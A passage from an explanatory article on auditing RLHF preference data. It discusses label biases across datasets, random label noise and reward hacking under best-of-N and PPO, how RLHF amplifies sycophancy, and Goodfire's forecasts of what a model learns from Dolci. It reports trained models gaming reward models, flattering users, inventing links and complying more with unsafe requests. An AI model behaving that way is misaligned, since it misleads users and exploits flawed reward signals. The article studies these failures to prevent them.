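The average share is 67%, which is impressive for four active features per pair, but it varies widely across datasets. The features account for nearly everything the reward model learned from LMArena and less than a third of what it learned from HH-RLHF. Sharma and colleagues came much closer to matching a reward model on HH-RLHF's helpfulness pairs. One likely reason is that GPT-4 read the prompt along with the responses, whereas the sparse autoencoder sees only the responses. Another is that, with questions such as "which is better written?", the features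 may have partly reflected GPT-4's overall opinion of a response.

As a further check, a language model compared the features with 5,000 explanations that annotators had written for their choices in Community Alignment. About 60% of the explanations matched at least one of the four active features, while 33% matched at least one of four inactive features. Wu's experiment with switched responses showed that people's explanations are unreliable, so this is supporting evidence at most.

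### What seven datasets reward

The results differ sharply between datasets. The third column gives the change in win rate at equal length, and the last gives the share of pairs in which the feature occurs.

| Dataset | Feature | Change in win rate | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Refuses the user's request | −31 points | 16% |
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold text | +19 | 45% |
| HH-RLHF | Engages with violent or illegal requests instead of refusing | −14 | 9% |
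| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 | 23% |
| PRISM | Won't give an opinion on controversial topics | −14 | 20% |
| Community Alignment | Uses prose instead of lists | −48 | 16% |
| Community Alignment | Emphasizes sustainability | −34 | 13% |
| Reddit | Uses informal language or slang | +7 | 10% |

Movva and colleagues calculate these changes by taking a response's win rate when it has the feature and subtracting its win rate when its rival has the feature. A 31-point gap against refusals therefore means that they win about 34.5% of the time and lose 65.5%. The 6-point effects in the sycophancy analysis are measured from 50%, so they would be about 12 points on this scale.

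The penalty for refusals was the largest effect in LMArena. When the researchers read the pairs with the highest values, they found mostly toxic or sexual requests that one model had refused and the other had fulfilled. But HH-RLHF's labels favor refusing violent or illegal requests. Developers often mix feedback datasets, and a reward model trained on both of these would get conflicting signals about refusals. The datasets also conflict on flippant jokes, which raise the win rate on LMArena and Reddit but lower it in HH-RLHF.

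Datasets also differ in which preferences they can measure. PRISM and Community Alignment both told their annotators to start conversations about values. PRISM drew its responses from 21 models, and they differ mainly in tone, style and whether they engage at all. Community Alignment asked one model for four responses with diverse values, which produced contrasts in content, such as luxury against budget travel. An auditor can check how responses differ before anyone pays for labels, while the developers can still change how they generate the responses.

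An average effect can also hide disagreement among annotators. Movva and colleagues used annotator identities to estimate a separate coefficient for each annotator in Community Alignment. The coefficients for prose over lists had a mean of −0.37 and a standard deviation of 0.42, which implies that about 18% of annotators prefer prose. Annotators were more divided on this feature than on any other.

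Across five datasets, 43 of the method's 50 features predicted the labels, compared with 28 of 50 principles from Inverse Constitutional AI. The method also found LMArena's preference for unsafe responses, which Inverse Constitutional AI missed. The principles tended to be broader, and on PKU-SafeRLHF more principles than features remained predictive when both were included in one regression. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026) also uses sparse-autoencoder features to find what separates chosen from rejected responses.

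### Where feature analysis goes wrong

Correctness is the most important property that these features capture poorly. Two answers that differ by one digit in a drug dose have nearly the same embedding, which is why Movva and colleagues removed objective questions. If an auditor left these questions in, annotators who carefully chose correct answers might seem to care mostly about formatting. Asking a language model which response is more truthful helps only as far as that model knows the facts.

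Some preferences may also be hard to describe. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared models that predict human choices from written criteria with models trained directly on the text. They used real choices, such as which papers reviewers accepted and which stories readers upvoted. Written criteria captured at least 85% of the predictable preference in fields such as law and journalism, but as little as 61% in fields where preferences were hardest to put into words, including creative writing and peer review. Spangher and colleagues do not claim that the remainder is tacit knowledge, but an auditor will not find that part of the reward with any list of named features.

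Wojtowicz and colleagues found that 15 named dimensions covered only 6% of the variation among language-model responses, compared with 14–17% for moral dilemmas, films and wines. But they compared responses from across the whole collection, so much of the remaining variation may just be differences in topic.

The names can mislead. Their average fidelity in *What's in My Human Feedback?* was 0.33, and with 300 test pairs, a name can pass with a correlation of about 0.18. In HH-RLHF, the estimated effect is +7 points for "provides direct advice instead of asking clarifying questions" and +3 for "asks for clarification instead of providing substantive advice". The smaller effect may be due to chance, but taken at face value, the estimates mean that the labels reward both a behavior and its opposite.

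The sustainability feature shows why an auditor has to read the pairs. In the examples, a user asks for elegant outfits for a formal event, and the losing response recommends renting or thrift shopping to be eco-friendly. Annotators were probably rejecting advice the user hadn't requested. Dislike of environmentalism would be an odd explanation for the 34-point preference against the feature, since three quarters of Community Alignment's annotators described themselves as politically center or left. A reward model could still learn to penalize sustainability in general, even when users ask about it.

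None of these methods can determine whether a preference is unwanted. LMArena's penalty for refusals is a serious fault if the labels are meant for training a model to follow a company's safety policy, but it is accurate if they are meant to record what the site's voters like. An auditor can make it harder to explain away awkward results by asking the developers, before running the regression, to write down which features the labels should reward, penalize or treat as neutral. For agreement with the user, they would need separate answers for when the user is right and when the user is wrong.

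## Whether random label noise predicts reward hacking

Some wrong labels follow no pattern. If 16% of the example file's labels are wrong, and the errors are unrelated to length, tone or any other feature of the responses, a regression on features won't find them. Researchers have studied such errors by deliberately adding them to datasets. Some found that reward-model accuracy held up well, but others, who optimized against the reward model, found that similar amounts of noise could produce reward hacking.

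### Accuracy after random flips

Shen and colleagues swapped the chosen and rejected responses in randomly chosen pairs from four public datasets. They trained reward models of 350 million to 7 billion parameters on the altered data and tested them on held-out pairs. With 30% of the labels flipped, the models kept between 79% and 95% of their peak accuracy. Models trained on UltraFeedback and a set of Chatbot Arena votes lost the least, at most 8% with any base model. Those trained on Anthropic's HH-RLHF kept 79% to 93% depending on the base model, so the result of this kind of stress test depends on the model as well as the dataset.

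Reporting accuracy as a percentage of its peak makes the loss look small, because random guessing is already right half the time. If a reward model's peak accuracy is 70%, keeping 95% of it means 67% accuracy. Keeping 79% means 55% accuracy, which is only about a quarter of the way from random guessing to the peak.

Accuracy holds up because random flips rarely change which response wins more often. Suppose careful annotators prefer A to B 90% of the time. After 30% random flips, A still wins 0.7 × 90% + 0.3 × 10%, or 66%, of the labels. A reward model with enough data still ranks A first, but A's lead in reward falls from 2.2 points to 0.66. Similarly, as Shen and colleagues added noise, their models' predicted probabilities clustered around 50%. On UltraFeedback the reward model also became better calibrated (its confidence matched its accuracy more closely), so good calibration is not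 evidence of clean labels.

*Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found a similar tolerance with labels on a seven-step scale, from "significantly worse" to "significantly better". The researchers replaced some labels with random steps on the scale and tested the resulting reward models on RewardBench. Replacing 25% made no difference to performance, and the models still learned something useful at 50%. A random step points the wrong way three times in seven, so replacing 25% of the labels reverses only about 11% of them. The researchers used their own training method, which fits the strength of each preference as well as its direction, and a standard reward model may tolerate less noise.

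### Optimizing against a noisy reward model

Neither study optimized anything against its reward models. Dubois, Li and colleagues did so in *AlpacaFarm* (2023), and noise mattered much more. They imitated human feedback with 13 simulated annotators, which were OpenAI language models with various prompts, and flipped 25% of the answers at random to mimic human inconsistency. They trained a reward model on labels for 10,000 instructions, then optimized a 7-billion-parameter language model against it. Their methods included proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and best-of-N sampling, in which the language model writes N responses and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. Best-of-N leaves the language model unchanged, and a larger N means stronger optimization. The better standard was the win rate against an older OpenAI model, judged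 by the same simulated annotators without the flips.

The win rate rose with optimization, peaked and then fell. It did the same when human crowdworkers supplied both the labels and the verdicts, but kept rising when a single GPT-4 prompt supplied both. To find out why, the researchers removed the flips and the variety of annotators separately and repeated best-of-N sampling. Without flips, more samples kept helping, whether there was one annotator or 13. Among flip rates of 0%, 17.5%, 25% and 35%, the decline first appeared at 25%, and overoptimization generally grew with the rate.

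It would be a mistake to treat 25% as a threshold. The flips came on top of disagreements that the simulated annotators already had, and at 17.5% a decline might have appeared with more samples. Dubois and colleagues also measured something that an auditor could compute before training, which is how often one label differs from the majority of three others:

| Source of the labels | Differs from the majority | Overoptimization |
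|---|---|---|
| One GPT-4 prompt | 10% | No |
| 13 simulated annotators | 26% | No |
| Human crowdworkers | 35% | Yes |
| 13 simulated annotators, 25% of labels flipped | 43% | Yes |

If the example file's errors are independent and equally likely on every pair, its figure is 21%, which is on the safer side of the gap. But four sources can't establish a cutoff, and they had different judges. GPT-4 graded the policies trained on GPT-4's labels, so any mistake GPT-4 makes consistently would count as quality.

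Dubois and colleagues also had people judge some of the policies. Before preference training, the language model won 44% of comparisons with the older OpenAI model. PPO on the noisy simulated labels left it at 43%, PPO on GPT-4's labels raised it to 50%, and PPO on the crowdworkers' labels raised it to 55%. The crowdworkers' labels were much less consistent than GPT-4's, so an auditor who chose the less noisy of those two datasets would have picked the one that produced the worse policy. Part of their labels' advantage probably came from having crowdworkers as the judges too.

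Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, varied label noise and the amount of data separately. They took a reward model trained on human preferences and treated its scores as true quality. They used it to label pairs for much smaller reward models, with 44 million parameters each, and trained these on 10,000, 20,000, 46,000 or 80,000 pairs with either none or 25% of the labels flipped. They then ran best-of-N on 800 prompts, with 12,600 responses per prompt, and tracked the true quality of the selected response.

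Hacking was worse with 25% noise and with less data, but it also occurred with no flipped labels. In some runs, true quality fell as soon as N rose above 1, and in others it fell and later recovered. The reward models were tiny, so their limited capacity to learn may explain some of the hacking without noise.

### Why accuracy and hacking come apart

Accuracy is an average over all pairs, whereas best-of-N depends on the few responses with the highest scores. Khalaf and colleagues illustrate the difference with a formula. Rank a model's responses by their learned score, and let x be a response's position, from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top. True quality is proportional to x¹²(1 − x), which rises until x is 0.92 and then drops to zero. The reward model is therefore right about the order of the bottom 92% of responses and exactly wrong about the order of the top 8%. It would still rank about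 98% of random pairs correctly. If the best response has a quality of 1, best-of-N gives these averages:

| N | True quality |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.19 |
| 12 | 0.68 |
| 100 | 0.27 |
| 1,000 | 0.03 |

Khalaf and colleagues also prove that, for best-of-N, average true quality has at most one turning point as N grows. A developer with a sample of trustworthy scores could use this to find where to stop increasing N.

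The formula doesn't explain where errors at the top come from. Random label noise can create them among kinds of response that are rare in the data. Suppose 10% of a model's responses are good, 85% are ordinary, and 5% belong to various bad kinds, such as answers that are in the wrong language or stop mid-sentence. The true Bradley–Terry scores of the good, ordinary and bad responses are 2, 0 and −2.2, so a bad response beats an ordinary one 10% of the time. The dataset has thousands of comparisons between good and ordinary responses, but only five for each bad kind, all against ordinary responses.

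Flipping 25% of the labels shrinks the good responses' learned lead over ordinary ones from 2 points to 0.8 and raises the bad kinds' win rate in the labels from 10% to 30%. A bad kind that wins four of its five comparisons gets a score of log(4/1), or 1.39, which is above the good responses' score only when the labels are noisy. The chance that a bad kind outscores the good responses therefore rises from 0.001%, when it has to win all five comparisons, to 3.1%, when four wins are enough.

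| N | True quality, clean labels | True quality, 25% flipped |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 16 | 1.63 | 1.49 |
| 100 | 2.00 | 1.40 |
| 1,000 | 2.00 | −1.30 |

The flips lower the reward model's accuracy on random pairs by just over one percentage point. But at N = 1,000, the samples have a 79% chance of including an overrated bad response, and the average result is worse than picking a response at random. Using twenty labels for each bad kind instead of five would cut the 3.1% to 0.03%, which fits Khalaf and colleagues' finding that hacking is worse with less data.

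The example assumes that the reward model scores each kind of bad response using only that kind's five labels. A real reward model also learns from similar responses, which could correct the score of a kind that got favorable labels by chance, or spread the error to other responses.

Real reward models can make very large errors. When a standard reward model in Afsharrad and colleagues' study ranked a RewardBench pair wrongly, it scored the worse response 3.8 points higher on average, and as much as 20 points higher. When a model trained with their method ranked a pair wrongly, the average gap was 0.5 points. Accuracy counts all these mistakes equally. But the two models' gaps are hard to compare, because reward scores have no fixed scale and a penalty in the new method may keep all its scores small.

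### Noise as lost data

Random label noise has much the same effect as losing part of the data. Randomly flipping a share e of the labels multiplies a win rate's margin over 50% by 1 − 2e, while chance variation stays about the same for close comparisons. Measuring the margin as precisely as with clean labels therefore takes 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many labels. At 25% noise, this is four times as many. At 16%, it is about twice as many, so the example file's 50,000 labels would be about as informative as 23,000 clean ones.

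In a large file, such a loss may matter little, provided that developers stop optimizing in time. Aouad and colleagues trained reward models on up to 300,000 pairs, using a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the source of both the labels and the true scores. They then drew the labels at random from the Bradley–Terry formula, which changed 33.6% of them. For each reward model, they tried values of N up to 8,192 and recorded the highest true quality. With and without noise, this peak grew with the number of pairs about as slowly as their model predicts. At that rate, going from 50,000 pairs to 23,000 lowers the achievable gain by only about 4%.

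The growth rate doesn't show how high the peak is, so noise may also have lowered the whole curve. The added noise fell mostly on close pairs, where a wrong label does less harm than on obvious pairs. Aouad and colleagues could find the peak because they had the true scores. A developer without a better standard may optimize well past the peak, where the harm appeared in *AlpacaFarm*.

### Hacking without wrong labels

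Reward hacking doesn't require any mistaken labels. Rashidinejad and Tian (2024), in *Sail into the Headwind*, analyze DPO and related methods when every label is an uncorrupted draw from a Bradley–Terry model. They trace one kind of hacking to poor coverage, meaning that some responses appear in very few comparisons.

Rashidinejad and Tian give an example with three possible responses. The data compares the good response many times but may include a bad one only once. If the bad response trails by one point, it wins that single comparison 27% of the time, and nothing else in the data contradicts the result. DPO training then makes the bad response more likely. For a dataset of any size, they can construct a case in which DPO and three similar methods have about a 10% chance of ending up more than 0.15 below the best available policy, on a quality scale from 0 to 1. The 10% is the 37% chance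 that exactly one comparison includes the bad response, multiplied by the 27% chance that the bad response wins it.

The reverse can happen too. A good response that the initial model already favours may lose its only comparison, and training then makes the model worse. Keeping the policy close to the reference model is not enough to prevent either outcome.

These are worst cases because the three responses are unrelated, whereas a language model can often judge an unfamiliar response by its resemblance to others. They still show that high agreement between annotators doesn't rule out reward hacking. If only five of the example file's 50,000 pairs include some rare kind of response, a random sample of 1,000 pairs will contain 0.1 such pairs on average. Whether agreement on that sample is 73% or 99%, it doesn't show how the reward model will score the rare kind.

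An auditor can check coverage separately, for example by sampling responses from the model developers are about to train and using text embeddings to count how many have close counterparts in the dataset. This check applies best to the start of training, because the policy will later write responses that the initial model rarely or never produced.

### Does reward-model accuracy forecast the trained policy?

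Researchers who clean preference data often judge their success by the accuracy of a reward model. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li et al., 2024) tested whether accuracy and similar measures predict what people think of the trained policy. The researchers used each of nine public reward models to choose training pairs for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which wrote 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts. The reward model's top choice became the chosen response, and a response drawn at random from its ranking became the rejected one. The researchers trained nine policies with DPO, put them on Chatbot Arena and collected 12,190 votes. Four of the nine scored slightly below the starting model, though within the margin of error.

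A reward model's accuracy at predicting other Chatbot Arena votes best forecast the policies' results, with a correlation of 0.77. Judging each reward model by its weakest categories of prompt raised the correlation to 0.80. Frick and colleagues suggest this is because a policy can exploit a weakness in any area. Scores on the original RewardBench correlated negatively with the results, so the choice of test matters.

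The correlation of 0.77 comes from only nine policies, so the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.95. The researchers also found it by comparing many metrics. Votes from the same site supplied both the test and the outcome, so voters' taste for a certain style could have raised the correlation. It fell slightly when the researchers adjusted the outcome for style.

DPO on a fixed set of responses also gives the policy less opportunity to exploit the reward model than reinforcement learning does. In a separate test on programming problems, where unit tests determine correctness, many reward models picked worse answers as the number of samples rose toward 32. Measures from such tests predicted the DPO policies' performance less well than accuracy did, but Frick and colleagues expect them to be more useful for methods with a higher risk of overoptimization.

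*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) compared best-of-N with PPO. Across 113 reward models, accuracy on the benchmark correlated at 0.87 with best-of-16 results on tasks such as maths, coding and factual questions. *RM-Bench* (2024) reports a similar pattern for maths and coding.

Benchmark scores predicted policy quality much less well with PPO. Malik and colleagues trained policies against 17 reward models, starting from a language model that averaged 54.1 on nine tasks. Very weak reward models gave worse policies, but those with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced policies of similar quality, close to the 60.3 that DPO had achieved with comparable data. Some of the highest-scoring reward models hardly helped because their developers had built them from a different model than the policy. A reward model trained on different prompts from the PPO prompts also gave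 poor results. The same labels could therefore lead to a good or a bad policy depending on which model developers train as the reward model, and the preference file contains no information about that choice.

These results are better evidence of whether a reward model is useful than of whether a policy will hack it. Best-of-16 is mild optimization. The KL divergence of best-of-N from the original model is log N − (N − 1)/N, which is 1.8 at N = 16 and 5.9 at N = 1,000. In the example with rare bad responses, clean and noisy labels gave similar quality at N = 16 and very different quality at N = 1,000. For PPO, Malik and colleagues reported the best checkpoint from each reward model's training runs, so their results exclude any later decline.

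Accuracy also doesn't measure how far apart the scores are. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin et al., 2025), which Malik and colleagues cite, found that the spread of a reward model's scores across a policy's responses also affects reinforcement learning. If a reward model ranks the responses correctly but gives them nearly equal scores, the policy gets only a weak signal to improve. Randomly flipping labels shrinks the differences between scores but mostly preserves the scores' order, so it could slow the policy's progress with little effect on accuracy. Developers can rescale the scores to compensate, but this also enlarges the errors.

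An auditor could look for hacking more directly by training a reward model on the file and testing the responses it scores highest. For each of a few dozen prompts, the auditor would draw 1,000 responses and ask reviewers to compare the highest-scoring response overall with the highest-scoring of the first 16. In the example with rare bad responses, reviewers would usually prefer the one chosen from 16 if the labels were noisy, but not if they were clean.

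## Whether systematic patterns in the labels predict what a model learns

Unlike random flips, a systematic bias adds an unwanted score difference that the policy can exploit wherever the favored feature can appear. In the example file, responses that agree with the user win 60% of otherwise equal comparisons. The auditor wants to know whether the trained model will agree with users more often, and by how much.

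### When optimization makes a behavior more common

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive a formula for the change. Let g be 1 if a response shows the behavior and 0 if it doesn't, and let s be the optimization strength, which is 1/β in the policy objective from earlier. (The paper uses β for the strength itself, so a larger β there means stronger optimization.) For a fully optimized policy,

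change in the share of responses with the behavior = Cov(g, e^(s × r)) / average of e^(s × r)

The covariance and the average are both taken over the starting model's own responses to a prompt. The covariance is positive when responses that show the behavior have a higher average e^(s × r) than those that don't. Optimization therefore increases a behavior if it goes together with high reward among the responses the model already gives. At low strength, the change is roughly s × Cov(g, r), so only the average scores matter, while at high strength the few highest-scoring responses largely determine the change. Shapira and colleagues prove a similar result for best-of-N sampling.

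Suppose the starting model agrees with the user in 30% of its responses, and all else is equal. The 60% win rate gives those responses a lead of 0.41 points, so optimization at strength s multiplies the odds of agreeing by e^(0.41 × s). At strength 5, the odds rise from 0.43 to 3.25, and the policy agrees in about 76% of its responses.

| | Before training | Strength 1 | Strength 5 | Strength 10 |
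|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% win rate | 30% | 39% | 76% | 96% |
| 60% win rate, then another 16% of labels flipped at random | 30% | 36% | 63% | 87% |
| 60% win rate, but a rare behavior | 1% | 1.5% | 7% | 37% |

The extra flips in the second row lower the win rate to 57% and the lead to 0.27 points. Agreement still grows, but more slowly. The last row shows that the starting model matters as much as the labels, because optimization can only reinforce responses that the model sometimes gives.

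The formula follows from the known form of the optimal policy, so it needs no experimental confirmation. How well it describes a real training run depends on how close the run gets to that optimum and on whether the auditor can estimate the scores.

In an earlier example, annotators cared only about length, and the coefficient for lists fell to zero once the regression included length. Training on those labels will still produce more lists if the starting model's longer responses also tend to contain them. The controlled coefficient helps explain the labels, but to forecast what the model will learn, the auditor should use the whole difference in score between the model's responses with lists and those without.

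### From annotators' choices to a score gap

Before training there are no scores, so Shapira and colleagues trace the gap back to the annotators. Take a prompt in which the user states a false belief. Draw one response that agrees with the user and one that corrects them, both from the starting model, and let P be the probability that an annotator prefers the one that agrees. Their statistic for annotator bias is

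B = average of log(P / (1 − P)) over all such pairs

If the Bradley–Terry model fits the annotators exactly and the reward model has unlimited data, B equals the average score gap between agreeing and correcting responses. If the fit is imperfect, the gap is at least

B − (average error in the predicted win rates) / (δ(1 − δ))

where every win rate, true or predicted, lies between δ and 1 − δ. For win rates between 10% and 90%, an average error of 2 percentage points subtracts 0.22 from the example file's 0.41. An error of 4 points subtracts 0.44, so the gap could be zero or negative.

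B can be negative even when agreeing responses have a high win rate, because a few responses that almost always lose can outweigh many that usually win. For example, if nine tenths of the agreeing responses beat corrections two thirds of the time, and the rest are gushing flattery that wins once in a thousand comparisons, agreeing responses win 60% overall but B is −0.07. Shapira and colleagues prove that B can be negative at any win rate below 100%.

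In this example, even the sign of B doesn't reliably predict whether agreement becomes more or less common. If all the corrections have the same score and the model starts at 30% agreement, very weak optimization makes agreement slightly less common. But by strength 5, the policy has stopped producing flattery and agrees with the user in 93% of its responses, because the milder agreeing responses have the highest scores. An auditor should look at the spread of scores within each group as well as the average.

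The paper's experiments start from three small, open reward models that other groups had trained on human comparisons, rather than computing B from labels. The prompts were factual questions in which the user suggested an answer or challenged the model's first one. For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 responses under instructions to support the user and 64 under instructions to be accurate. The responses written to support the user had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts.

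Shapira and colleagues then ran best-of-N with a different language model. As N grew, agreement became more common on the prompts where it had scored higher and less common on the others. This is partly a consistency check, since they used the same reward model to measure the gap and select the responses, but it does show that a gap measured on one model's responses can hold for another's. The two sets of instructions may have produced different styles, and the researchers did not control for length or warmth, so agreement may not account for the whole gap.

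The theory also suggests a minimal repair. In the example file, subtracting 0.41 points from agreeing responses whenever the user is wrong would keep agreement at 30%. Of all the policies that don't increase agreement, the resulting policy is the closest to the ordinary trained one. The repair requires a reliable detector of agreement and a way to know when the user is wrong. Shapira and colleagues did not test it.

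### Goodfire's forecasts

Bhalla and colleagues studied both the preference pairs and the policy trained on them. They work with Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of neural networks. Their main dataset was Dolci, about 260,000 preference pairs that the research institute Ai2 assembled for its open Olmo 3 models. Many of Dolci's labels come from a language-model judge or rules of thumb, so measuring agreement between people would not help much.

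Their method resembles the sparse-autoencoder analysis of Movva and colleagues, but it takes its features from inside the model that is about to be trained instead of from a text embedding. The researchers first fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on example answers, as developers usually do before preference training. They then took these steps:

1. Run the model over both responses in every pair and record how often each of about 65,000 features is active.
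2. Group features that tend to occur together. This gave 814 groups, such as one for scripture and religious practice.
3. Sort the pairs into 512 topics according to which groups appear in either response. This step ignores the labels, because sorting by what the labels favor would make the next steps circular.
4. Give each pair a score for each group: the share of the group's features that are active only in the chosen response, minus the share active only in the rejected one. A feature counts as active if it fires on more than 1% of the response's tokens (words or parts of words).
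5. Compare the average score within a topic with the average in the rest of the dataset. Keep differences that have the same sign in two halves of the data, and rank them by size.

Suppose a group has ten features. If four are active only in the chosen response and one only in the rejected response, the pair scores 0.3. If the average score is 0.3 within a topic and 0.1 elsewhere, the labels favor this group of features unusually strongly on that topic. Comparing topics removes effects that occur throughout the dataset, such as those caused by longer chosen responses. It would also remove a real bias that is equally strong on every topic, so an auditor should check the overall averages too.

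A second version of the method selects the pairs whose prompts most strongly show some concept, such as speculative physics, and tests whether their chosen responses differ from the rejected ones in an unusual way. This can separate a preference for refusing dangerous requests from a preference for refusing ordinary requests for advice, which an average over all prompts would mix together. In both versions, a language model describes the groups, and a person reads the examples.

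To test the forecasts, Bhalla and colleagues trained the model on Dolci with DPO. They had it respond to Dolci's prompts before and after training and measured how much each group of features changed. The forecasts accounted for 90% of the variation in these changes (an R² of 0.9) for features across the dataset, and 58% for features tied to particular prompts. The researchers expected the second figure to be lower because such prompts often make up only about 0.1% of the data, or some 260 pairs.

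### What the model learned from Dolci

The analysis showed that some Dolci pairs favor compliance with unsafe requests. After DPO, all four models that the researchers tried, from 7 to 70 billion parameters, did refuse fewer harmful requests on standard tests, though the largest was trained on a different preference dataset.

*Predictive Data Debugging*, Goodfire's own account of the work, attributes many of the problem pairs to fictional framing. When a user asked for details of an illegal gun modification for a thriller, the model refused before DPO and tried to help afterwards. But the models also refused fewer harmless requests after DPO, so part of the lost safety came from a general drop in refusals, and users would welcome some of that drop.

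The version that starts from prompts found narrower problems. After DPO, the model gave many more links when users asked for resources on sensitive topics, and the researchers found that it had invented almost all of them. It also began to praise users who asked nonsensical but profound-sounding questions about physics, which it had answered neutrally and factually before DPO. Scores on general sycophancy tests barely changed, so a developer who relied on them would have missed the new praise.

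One group of pairs involved a request that an auditor would be unlikely to think of testing. The prompts asked for fan fiction in which characters relax in a pond and pass gas, and the smell kills nearby fish. The chosen responses contained the scene, and the rejected ones were polite refusals. After DPO, the model wrote such stories enthusiastically.

Finding these patterns was easier than preventing their effects. Adjusting the reward to favor refusals of harmful requests raised the refusal rate while preserving much of DPO's improvement on other tasks. But of four behaviors tied to particular prompts, even the best correction had a statistically reliable effect on only one, inventing links, and it did not eliminate that behavior.

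Filtering questionable fan fiction out of the preference data did not stop the model from becoming more willing to write it. Bhalla and colleagues found a much larger set of similar examples in the earlier fine-tuning data. They suspect that other preference pairs had strengthened a tendency the model already had. An auditor who looked only at the preference data could correctly identify the problem pairs but wrongly predict the effect of deleting them.

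### How much the forecasts prove

An R² of 0.9 is impressive, but the forecast and the outcome are measured with the same autoencoder features. If the autoencoder fails to represent some change in the model, that change is missing from both and can't lower the R². Both are also measured on Dolci's own prompts. DPO trains a model to favor the kinds of response that the labels chose for those prompts, so a close match partly shows that the training worked. The R² doesn't measure how the model behaves on other prompts, which is where misgeneralization would appear.

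A forecast based on counts of words, headings and refusals would be a useful comparison, because it might predict much of the same change. If it did, the autoencoder would be most valuable for finding rare patterns such as the physics flattery. The paper's main text and appendix are also inconsistent about which layer of the model the autoencoder took its input from and which texts the researchers trained it on, so another team would have trouble repeating the work exactly.

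The refusal tests are better evidence, because they use outside prompts and don't depend on the autoencoder's features. But the researchers chose to present the most interesting and egregious behaviors they found. Those cases show that the method can find real problems, but they don't show how many alarming groups of features are harmless.

Bhalla and colleagues also planted traits in the data, including cheerfulness, overconfidence and a habit of bringing up goblins, which was based on a real case at OpenAI. For about 5% of Dolci's prompts, they generated new pairs in which the chosen response had the trait and the rejected one was neutral. They also rewrote about 5% of the answers in the earlier fine-tuning data because, as the covariance formula implies, preference training can hardly teach a trait that the model never shows. The trained model mentioned goblins in about half of its responses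 on one set of tests, and several corrections during training greatly reduced this rate.

Goodfire presents the goblin test as evidence that its method can both find a known problem and remove it. The paper supports the claim about removal better than the claim about finding, because the researchers already knew which traits they had planted and built a detector for each one from separate examples written for that purpose. To test discovery, one team would have to plant the traits and another would have to look for them without knowing what they were.

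Goodfire also has a commercial interest in the result, since it is building the method into Silico, its platform for companies that train models. Ai2 (2026) published a favorable account in September, but it describes Goodfire's experiments without replicating them. Ai2 is slightly more cautious, writing that Goodfire traced "part of" the loss of safety to particular Dolci examples. Ai2 also explains that the work was possible because it had published the individual responses, training recipes and intermediate models, which let Goodfire change one component and compare the result with an official Olmo model.

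### Changing the labels and training again

A forecast of what a model learns can be right even if the suspicious pairs are not the cause. Changing those pairs and retraining is a more direct test of whether they are.

The labels in LMArena strongly penalize refusals. Movva and colleagues selected up to 1,000 pairs in which one response most clearly refused an unsafe request and the other complied, and flipped the labels to favor the refusal. They trained a 3-billion-parameter reward model on the data with and without the flips. The flips raised its accuracy on the safety part of RewardBench 2 from 8.9% to 46.2%, while its accuracy on other skills stayed about the same. The paper calls this a 37% gain, meaning 37 percentage points.

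Guessing would give 25% on this test, and purely random labels would have left the reward model near that level. A score of 8.9% therefore means it had learned to prefer unsafe responses. The experiment is good evidence that a small, identifiable group of labels was largely responsible. But the repaired model still got more than half of the safety questions wrong, and the researchers did not use it to train a language model. Flipping the labels counts as correcting them only if they were meant to follow a safety policy.

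In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) examined 2,500 pairs from a public dataset used to train four reward models. They looked for five features: length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. When only one response in a pair used list formatting, the labels favored that response 65.5% of the time. For jargon, the figure was 54.4%.

To see what the reward models had learned, the researchers had a language model rewrite answers so that one version had much more of a feature and the two versions were otherwise as similar as possible. People then compared 100 such pairs for each feature, with three judgments per pair. The reward models preferred the version with lists in 89.5% of pairs, compared with 65.5% in the training labels.

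The reward models may have learned the bias accurately, even though that increase looks like exaggeration. A 65.5% win rate corresponds to a lead of 0.64 points. A reward model that had learned exactly this lead would always score the version with lists higher if the two versions were otherwise equal. A mild preference in the labels therefore becomes a fixed rule when only the order of the scores matters, as in best-of-N sampling.

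The strength of a pattern in the labels also didn't predict where the reward models would differ most from people. The models disagreed with the majority of human judges on only about 15% of pairs for lists, where the pattern was strong, because people liked the lists too. They disagreed on more than half of pairs for jargon, where the labels showed only a slight preference. Across the five features, the amount of a feature had an average correlation of +0.36 with the reward models' choices and −0.12 with people's. These averages show that the models relied on the features more than people did, but they don't measure how well a pattern in the labels predicts a bias in the model, and five features are too few to estimate that reliably.

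Bharadwaj and colleagues then trained the reward models on extra pairs in which the rejected response was rewritten to contain more of an unwanted feature. Average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, mostly because of large improvements on jargon and vagueness. But disagreement rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy. The reward models had already chosen the sycophantic version less often than people did, so training them against sycophancy moved them further from human judgments. Designers who want candid answers might still prefer the retrained models.

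### Patterns that nobody can see in the text

All of these methods look for differences that a person could recognize in the responses. *From Data to Behavior* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tried to forecast the effects of data that looks harmless, using ordinary fine-tuning examples rather than preference pairs. In one test, people and language models had removed every example that seemed related to pandas, but training on the rest still made a model more likely to name the panda as its favorite animal.

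The method, which addresses a task called Data2Behavior, averages the model's internal activity over the training examples without training on them. It then adds a multiple of this average to the model's activity while the model answers test questions. The table shows how often Qwen3-14B named each target.

| Target | Before training | After training | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4% | 30.0% | 25.8% |
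| The UK | 5.4% | 11.2% | 13.0% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 98.4% | 22.0% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 3.4% | 83.0% |

The forecasts for the panda and the UK were close. The forecast for Reagan was in the right direction but missed most of the change, and the one for New York was completely wrong. Training on ordinary data without the hidden preference also lowered the New York figure, to 0.8%, so the fall probably came from some other effect of fine-tuning.

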